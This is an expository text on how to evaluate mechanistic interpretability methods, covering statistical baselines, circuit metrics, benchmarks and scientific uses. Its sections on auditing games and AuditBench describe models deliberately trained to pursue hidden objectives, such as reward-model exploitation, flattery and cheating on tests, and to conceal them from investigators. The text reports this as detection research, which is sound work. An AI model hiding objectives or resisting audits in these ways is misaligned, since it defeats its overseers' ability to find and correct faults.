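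Their experiments went beyond the theorem to networks that can't do the task. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and random weights, and the map was a small neural network that can also run backwards. Accuracy reached 100% on sentences like the one about the mango. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, accuracy for a small random network was over 80%. The map was evidently performing the task itself, much as a large probe can memorise its labels. With a linear map, accuracy for the 410-million-parameter model came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

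Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test informative, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, which may be false. The choice of map can change the conclusion. In the network trained on the equality task, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, as if the intermediate results were no longer there, but non-linear maps detected them in every layer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. A researcher can at least report the accuracy that the same kind of map achieves on a random network.

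### An explanation as an estimate

The salmon paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers infer it from a limited number of runs, and they might have inferred something else with other texts or another random seed. So it needs an error bar and a null hypothesis, the uninteresting alternative that it has to outperform.

Suppose a method scores 84% on a trained network, where guessing would give 50%. The researcher then gives the network random weights, repeats the whole analysis and gets 78%. Of the 34 points above guessing, 28 were available without any training, so only the other 6 could be evidence about what the network learned.

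Those 6 points need an error bar too. If each score comes from 500 separate test sentences, the 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 11 points, and that ignores how much random networks differ from one another. To include this variation, Méloux and colleagues repeat the analysis on many random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

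A small p means a random network would rarely do as well. If none of 20 random networks reaches 84%, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If two do, p is 3/21, or 0.14.

They applied this to probes on BERT, using 20 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. In a third experiment, they probed a small Pythia model for the locations of places. They kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them, to find out what those layers added. By the final layers, probes on the trained model did clearly better than probes on the partly randomised one.

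The sentiment result is weaker than it may sound. With 20 copies, p can't be lower than 0.048, so a layer fails if even one copy matches or beats the trained model by chance. The trained model's advantage over the copies also grew in the later layers, which suggests that BERT did learn something about sentiment. Testing many layers also raises the risk of false positives, as in the salmon example. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 12, and a layer would then need at least 239 random copies to pass.

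Méloux and colleagues call it "a very low bar" to require that an explanation fit a trained network better than a random one. This test rules out explanations that would fit any network, but a wrong explanation of a trained network can still pass. They want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. If several explanations then do equally well, researchers should report all of them, as pollsters report a range.

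### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole network, complete if it leaves out nothing that matters, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit of three heads, A, B and C, and measures how strongly the network and the circuit each prefer the right answer:

| Heads removed | Whole network | Circuit |
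|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| A | 8 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 9 |

The circuit's faithfulness is 9/10, or 90%. Removing A hurts the circuit much more than the network, so something outside the circuit must be able to stand in for A. The circuit is therefore incomplete. Removing C makes no difference, so the circuit may not be minimal. But C could be a backup for B, like the backup heads in GPT-2's circuit for choosing between two names. The researcher would need to remove B and C together before discarding C.

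Barez and colleagues propose a broader evaluation with five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match real effects? | Correlation between a part's score and the effect of changing it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts explain? | Share of prompts on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
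| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Effects of removing them, and of removing everything else |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | How much better people predict the model with it than without it |

Barez and colleagues use "sufficiency" to mean the share of the behaviour that remains when only the chosen parts are working. This is close to what Wang and colleagues called "faithfulness" in their circuit study of GPT-2, so anyone comparing two "faithfulness" scores should check what each one measures.

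Specificity, the share of the total damage that falls on the ability being studied, is easy to overlook. Suppose removing some neurons lowers a model's score on state capitals from 10 to 4, on arithmetic by 5 and on spelling by 1. The necessity score of 0.6 suggests that these neurons deal with capitals, but the specificity is 6/(6 + 5 + 1), or 0.5, because half the damage is to other abilities. Barez and colleagues also recommend removing the same number of random parts for comparison. They concede that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary and that measuring all five dimensions may be impractical in large studies.

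Shared benchmarks make it easier to compare methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and others released in 2025, has standard tasks for testing the circuits that methods find and where they locate a particular variable. For circuits, it combines faithfulness scores from different tasks and settings. RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate the features for a given concept, and SAEBench tests SAEs on practical tasks as well as on reconstruction. These benchmarks can show that one method finds more faithful circuits than another, but a faithfulness score can't distinguish between circuits that are equally faithful, such as the 85 perfect XOR circuits.

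### Looking for a hidden objective

Another check uses a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a property, so that they know the right answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and others ran such a test as a game. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then had to find the objective.

Three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the teams' techniques included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Success depended heavily on having samples of that data, and the team without them failed.

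The game is good evidence that investigators can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. It is much weaker evidence for interpretability tools, because the successful teams could also search the data. Later tests of natural language autoencoders on a similar model raise the same doubt, since plain text search worked well there. Only one team failed, which is too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck. The same teams can't replay the game with one tool removed, because they already know the answer.

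### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. This is a lenient test for a behaviour as common as flattery, but it was the same for every set of tools.

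| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion has the model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. User sampling, which comes from the 2025 game, has the model write the user's next message, which may contain information it has learned not to give as the assistant. Prefilling lets the agent write the start of the model's reply.

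Tools that read or change activations helped with some models. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average. SAEs did help with a model biased against AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 attempts. Activation oracles raised them to 14, and prefilling with a second model's prompts raised them to 15.

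A tool could also find the right evidence without helping the agent. In a model that cheated by writing code to fit the test cases, SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. When the agent had to write its own prompts for text completion, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its attempts. Some of these failures may therefore be due to a weak agent, and a more capable one might get more out of the same tools.

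### Planted and natural properties

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training changes only a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. A similar effect probably made Anthropic's sleeper agents easier to detect with simple probes.

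The method of planting also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing their behaviour. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points on that group. Text completion reached 86.6% on the easiest group, probably because it prompts the model to produce text like the documents it learned from. A natural fault might not come from such documents.

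Planted behaviours can be harder to find in one respect, because these researchers trained their models not to admit to them. Most models with natural faults have had no such training, and some natural faults are obvious from a model's replies. So a success rate on planted behaviours isn't a good estimate of the rate on natural ones. It is more useful for comparing tools, provided that the comparison covers several ways of planting behaviours.

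Researchers can check an explanation of a natural case when independent evidence turns up later, as the faulty training examples did for Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian. Such cases are valuable, but researchers can't produce them on demand.

### A checklist for readers

- Is the claim that the network contains some information, that it uses the information, or that it computes its answer in a particular way? Each needs more evidence than the one before.
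- What does the same method score on random networks, and how many did the researchers try?
- How many features, layers or prompts did they examine before choosing the ones they report?
- Did the explanation correctly predict something new, including on inputs chosen to catch it out?
- When they changed the parts in question, did the behaviour change more than when they changed random parts or other likely places? What else changed?
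- Could a different explanation have passed the same tests?
- Does a simpler method do the job as well?
- If they planted the property, does the method still work when someone plants it another way?

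## Which parts are ordinary machine learning

Most of the questions on that checklist would be familiar to a statistician. A doctor with a new formula for predicting heart attacks also has to show that it beats a simpler formula and still works at another hospital. The questions overlap because most methods in mechanistic interpretability are standard tools of statistics and machine learning. Researchers fit them to a network's activations much as other people fit them to hospital records or house prices.

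### The same tools with a different object

On one view, mechanistic interpretability is ordinary machine learning with a new object of study and a new purpose. In a typical machine-learning project, a company fits a model to data about its customers and uses it to predict what they will do. In mechanistic interpretability, the data are numbers from inside another model. The researcher fits a regression or an autoencoder to them, or trains a language model to describe them, and uses the result to learn about the model they came from. Often nobody deploys the fitted model.

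Sometimes the match is almost exact. In 1996 Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso, a form of regression that predicts an outcome y from many variables while using only a few of them. It minimises

|y − Xb|² + λ Σ |bᵢ|

where X holds the variables and b holds the weight on each. The formula for training an SAE has the same form:

|h − W₂z|² + λ Σ zᵢ

If the decoder W₂ stays fixed, finding the best strengths z for one activation is a lasso problem in which no weight may be negative. When a single variable of length 1 is in use, the lasso makes its weight too small by λ/2, the same shrinkage as in the earlier example with three arrows. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the shrinkage comes with the lasso and that statisticians have studied it thoroughly, and proposes a remedy.

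Several writers have made parts of this argument, and Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) come closest to making all of it in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They treat an explanation as a statistic of a function, a rule that reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, much as an average reduces a dataset to one. Their paper is mainly about other explanation methods, but near the end they write that many mechanistic methods "literally perform statistical research on the dataset of neural network activations".

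Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), a group of twelve statisticians, take a similar view in *High-Dimensional Statistics*. They compare training a linear probe to fitting a regression, and finding a circuit to selecting a few useful variables from a very large number.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, wrote that interpretability in its most general form is "not substantially different" from data science and applied statistics. This gives the argument less support than it seems to, because they were explaining why they wanted a narrower definition. Under that definition, a researcher uses a model to learn about whatever the data describe, such as a disease, while someone auditing Claude wants to learn about the model itself.

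Christopher Potts wrote a rap about the dispute over steering with SAEs that insults both SAEs and the causal methods he himself works on. In his annotations to it, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), he describes distributed alignment search, the usual way to learn a linear map for a causal abstraction test, as essentially training a classifier.

In his example, a model answers "2 * (3 + 5) =" with 16. The researcher replaces part of its activation with the same part from "3 * (2 + 1) =". If that part holds the sum in brackets, the model should compute 2 × 3 and answer 6, so 6 becomes the label. Training adjusts the map so that the model's answers match such labels as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. This is supervised learning on counterfactual examples.

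| Method | Underlying tool | What researchers fit | What they use it to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables for attention heads | Matrix multiplication | Nothing | What a head can attend to or copy |
| Weight decomposition | Matrix factorisation | Simple parts that add up to the weights | These parts are the network's mechanisms |
| Probe | Logistic regression | A direction that predicts a label | The activations contain the property |
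| Sparse autoencoder | Sparse coding | A long list of directions | The network represents these properties |
| Activation patching | Controlled experiment | Nothing | This activation affects the answer |
| Distributed alignment search | Supervised learning | A linear map | The network stores a variable here |
| Steering | Difference between two averages, or a direction from another method | One vector | This direction influences behaviour |
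| Attribution graph | Sparse regression and gradients | Substitutes for the feed-forward blocks | The answer came about through these steps |
| Jacobian lens | Averaged gradients | One matrix per layer | The model is disposed to say this word |
| Activation oracle | Fine-tuning | A language model | The activation contains this answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | Autoencoder and reinforcement learning | Two copies of the model | This text describes the activation |

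### What the argument demands of researchers

If a probe is a regression, it can fail in all the ways that regressions do, so it needs the usual precautions. The first is to compare it with a simpler method. Google DeepMind gives practical reasons for trying simple methods first and makes no claim about what kind of science the field is. It points out that in the experiment on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, despite all the work researchers had put into SAEs.

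Researchers also need more held-out data than they might expect. According to Potts, they commonly run distributed alignment search on nearly every activation vector in a model and compare the test scores. Suppose a researcher tries 100 places, none of which stores the variable, and tests each on 100 examples where guessing gives 50%. The best of the 100 will typically score about 62% by luck. To check whether that score holds up, the researcher needs a separate set of examples that was not used to choose the place. Maleki and colleagues want statisticians to develop methods for such mass screening, partly because many current findings depend on small sets of examples.

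The same problem affects methods that supposedly need no labels. Potts observes that researchers often change an SAE's settings and retrain it when it fails to produce the features they expected. He calls this an informal kind of supervised learning.

Findings can also be tested under changed conditions. In Potts's experience, the structure that causal methods find in random networks doesn't carry over to new cases in any meaningful way, so testing on new cases is the best protection against being misled by it. But a researcher who has trained on every relevant example has none left to test with. Murdoch and colleagues say that researchers shouldn't interpret a part of a model that changes when the data change slightly. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that reporting one unstable result as the answer can create unjustified confidence that a model is safe.

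Bordt and colleagues also require that researchers be able to say what question a number answers. People regularly mistake a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although its definition is clear and statisticians have taught it for generations. A score from a new interpretability method has no such tradition of teaching. Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as "trust".

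Some researchers don't want the field to become this strict. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative, and Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that researchers who are still working out their goals need room to explore without benchmarks. Potts has some sympathy for this argument but thinks that, without shared tests, attention goes to groups that are already popular. He and his colleagues built AxBench in a few months with little money.

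Méloux and colleagues want error bars on nearly all results, but they exempt work that only generates hypotheses. That exemption seems right, because a researcher can get an idea from a few examples and a hunch but needs the full set of tests before presenting it as a fact about the model.

### Two methods that fit nothing

Two rows of the table fit the argument poorly. Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads could operate by multiplying matrices already in the model, without training anything new.

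Statisticians read weights too. If a regression predicts a house's price as $50,000 plus $2,000 per square metre, anyone can read the effect of an extra square metre from the formula. Murdoch and colleagues describe reading a sparse model's coefficients in this way as a standard form of interpretation. Reading a deep network's weights is similar, except that single weights rarely mean anything, so the reader has to combine them first.

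Researchers also rely on data when they claim that a network uses the mechanism they have read from its weights. In the study of modular addition, much of the evidence was the share of variation in the activations that a formula explained, which is a usual measure of how well a regression fits. The objection is still partly right, because working out what a set of weights can do is closer to algebra than to machine learning.

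Activation patching is harder to class as ordinary data science, because few data scientists can rerun exactly what they study with one thing changed. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts describes networks as closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and argues that they should be much easier to understand than living things. Méloux and colleagues also consider the field unusually fortunate, partly because researchers can build random networks for comparison. Murdoch and colleagues treat causal inference as a separate subject, so their remark about data science doesn't cover activation patching.

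Experiments have been part of statistics since Ronald Fisher designed crop trials in the 1920s, and websites test different versions of a page on their visitors every day. Patching is also an ordinary kind of experiment, but the researcher has such unusual access to the model that "experimental science" is a better name for this part of the field than "data science".

Even with exact replay, the results can be hard to interpret. Potts cites recent work finding that activations after an intervention always differ in non-trivial ways from those the network produces on its own. An experiment may therefore reveal a route through the network that no real input would use. He compares this to learning that you could sing beautiful arias, but only under impossible cosmic circumstances, a fact you might reasonably not care about.

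### Can a predictor be an explanation?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, compares the step from older interpretability methods to mechanistic ones with the step from fitting a black-box regression to identifying a causal mechanism. A regression can predict an outcome without explaining it, as a barometer does with storms. Mechanistic interpretability might therefore seem to have the wrong tools, since it relies on regressions.

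A good explanation of a network has to predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish predictive accuracy, how well a model fits the world, from descriptive accuracy, how well an interpretation fits the model. Suppose a network answers 90 out of 100 questions about state capitals correctly. If someone explains the network by saying that it gives the correct capital, the explanation will mispredict its answers to the other 10 questions, even though the capitals it predicts are correct.

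Méloux and colleagues extend this to causes. They measure the error of an explanation e as

L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

where D measures the difference between two answers, and the average covers a chosen set of questions q. Some of these can be about interventions, such as "what would the network output if this activation were 3?" The researcher then picks the explanation with the lowest error, just as someone fitting a regression picks the line with the lowest error. Probe accuracy, circuit faithfulness and the score in a causal abstraction test are all special cases with different questions. A barometer would do badly on such a test, because forcing its needle down doesn't bring rain.

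This is a good reply, and it shows that a causal explanation can also be a fitted model, but it leaves part of the problem unsolved. Several explanations may have equally low errors, as they did for the small XOR network. Méloux and colleagues suggest allowing fewer kinds of explanation or considering more kinds of intervention, but they give an example where two explanations are mirror images and equally simple, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them. An explanation needs low error, but it can be accurate and still too complicated to help anyone, since people can follow only a handful of interacting parts in their heads.

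### Instruments that nobody understands

Training a second network to explain the first leaves two networks that nobody understands. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes activation oracles as "closer to a learned interface over activations" than to a mechanistic explanation. Older methods have the same problem. Bordt and colleagues point out that many explanation algorithms are so complex that researchers run experiments to find out what they do, as they would with any other black box.

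Scientists can rely on an instrument without understanding how it works. People used thermometers for well over a century before physicists had a good theory of heat, because they could check the readings against ice and boiling water. Researchers check activation oracles in a similar way, by testing them on models in which they have planted secrets, so they already know the correct answers.

Success with planted secrets doesn't guarantee success with a deception that developed by accident, just as a mercury thermometer that passes both checks is no use in a furnace, because mercury boils at 357 °C. If a linear probe does nearly as well as a verbaliser, the probe is usually the better choice, because researchers know much more about how it fails. The verbaliser is worth using when nobody knows what to probe for.

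### Saliency maps and LIME

An older and larger group of methods than mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's individual predictions in terms of the input. A saliency map typically shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. LIME, from 2016, makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear regression to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

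A small example shows what these methods provide. Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, so it outputs 3 for the inputs 3 and 1. Raising the first input by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output, and raising the second by 0.1 adds 0.3. LIME would therefore give the inputs weights of about 1 and 3. For the inputs 1 and 3, the weights would be about 3 and 1. Both explanations are correct for small changes, but neither reveals that the model multiplies. A researcher who traced the computation inside the model would hope to find the multiplication.

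These explanations are also easy to misread. Suppose another model outputs its input or 1, whichever is smaller. At an input of 2, a small change doesn't affect the output, so the input gets a saliency of zero, although setting it to zero would change the output from 1 to 0. Bordt and colleagues list "zero means irrelevant" among the common mistakes. They are more troubled that methods meant to show which inputs were important often give very different answers for the same prediction. These methods can't all be measuring the same thing. Méloux and colleagues note that some saliency maps still look plausible after the model's weights have been randomised. Researchers reported this problem in 2018, years before anyone found it in SAEs.

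Using ordinary tools doesn't distinguish mechanistic interpretability from the rest of explainable AI, since LIME is a regression. Unlike mechanistic methods, LIME doesn't use the model's internals. Bordt and colleagues also point out that LIME applies the same procedure to every model, while a mechanistic researcher searches for a statistic that suits one particular network. This search can reveal much more, but it also gives the researcher many more chances to find a pattern that isn't there.

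Some methods in this older group have a very clear meaning. For example, a rejected applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation that the bank's model would have approved the loan if their income had been $4,000 higher. Bordt and colleagues approve of counterfactual explanations because everybody can see which question they answer, but these explanations still don't show how the model works.

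### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models they can read for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make that model unnecessary, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

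Readable models also have limits. Bordt and colleagues discuss generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see exactly how it affects a patient's predicted risk, but the curves don't show whether the model would discriminate against some group in practice, which takes a separate measurement of fairness.

Murdoch and colleagues think that readable models work best when the relationship in the data is fairly simple, and that explaining a finished model is most useful when the relationship is complex. Rudin's case is therefore strong for courts and banks, where a short list of rules may work as well as any other model, but weak for systems like Claude, because nobody has a readable model that can write software or translate a novel. Google DeepMind reports some progress on networks that are interpretable by design, but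 sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

Researchers can also study a network to learn about the subject it was trained on. Sharkey and colleagues call this "microscope AI". This use fits Murdoch and colleagues' definition better than auditing a chatbot does.

Chess is a good place to try it, because the program AlphaZero taught itself to play far better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract ideas from it that grandmasters didn't already have. They used familiar tools at every step:

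1. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The better version was strong enough to expect 68% of the points against the other, so whatever it knew that the other didn't was probably something subtle.
2. For each idea, they looked for a direction in the activations that scored AlphaZero's chosen line of play above lines it had rejected. They minimised the sum of the direction's absolute entries, which is the lasso's penalty again.
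3. They tested whether the idea could help another player. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in such positions, trained it on some examples, and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tried to rebuild each remaining direction by linear regression, once from activations in AlphaZero's games and once from activations in human games. They kept the ones that AlphaZero's games rebuilt better, which eliminated another 27.1%.

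Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the surviving ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. The paper gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
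| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth by only one puzzle. Improvement in players this strong after one short study is remarkable, but the later puzzles may have been easier. "Correct" also meant choosing AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may simply have become better at guessing its moves. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to test these explanations.

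Schut and colleagues did compare training on examples of an idea with training on random positions when they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, and the examples helped much more. The evidence that these ideas can be taught is therefore stronger for machines than for grandmasters.

It is also uncertain how new the ideas are. In one position AlphaZero moved its bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, then retreated the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3 and afterwards called AlphaZero's move "clever". Strong players already knew this kind of provocation. Schut and colleagues think the new idea may be AlphaZero's plan for one possible reply, which was to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop to get a better position later.

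### Biology and medicine

Ideas about chess are unusually easy to check because researchers can play them out. Testing an idea in biology may take months of laboratory work. In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a language model that reads proteins, written as strings of amino acids, instead of text. They found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules, compared with at most 46 neurons in a layer.

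Features that match known concepts show that the model has learned some biology, but they add nothing to what biologists know. It is more interesting when a feature for a binding site is active on a protein that has no such site in the database. Either the feature is wrong or the database is incomplete, and a biologist can find out which.

Goodfire reported in 2026 that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood relied heavily on the fragments' length. This suggested a new kind of marker for the disease. To be useful, the marker has to work on patients from other clinics, since fragment length might also depend on how a laboratory stored the blood.

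In a well-known project on pneumonia, researchers trained a readable model on hospital records, and it learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real because doctors knew these patients were in particular danger and sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The researchers had read the model correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have discharged some of the patients who most needed care.
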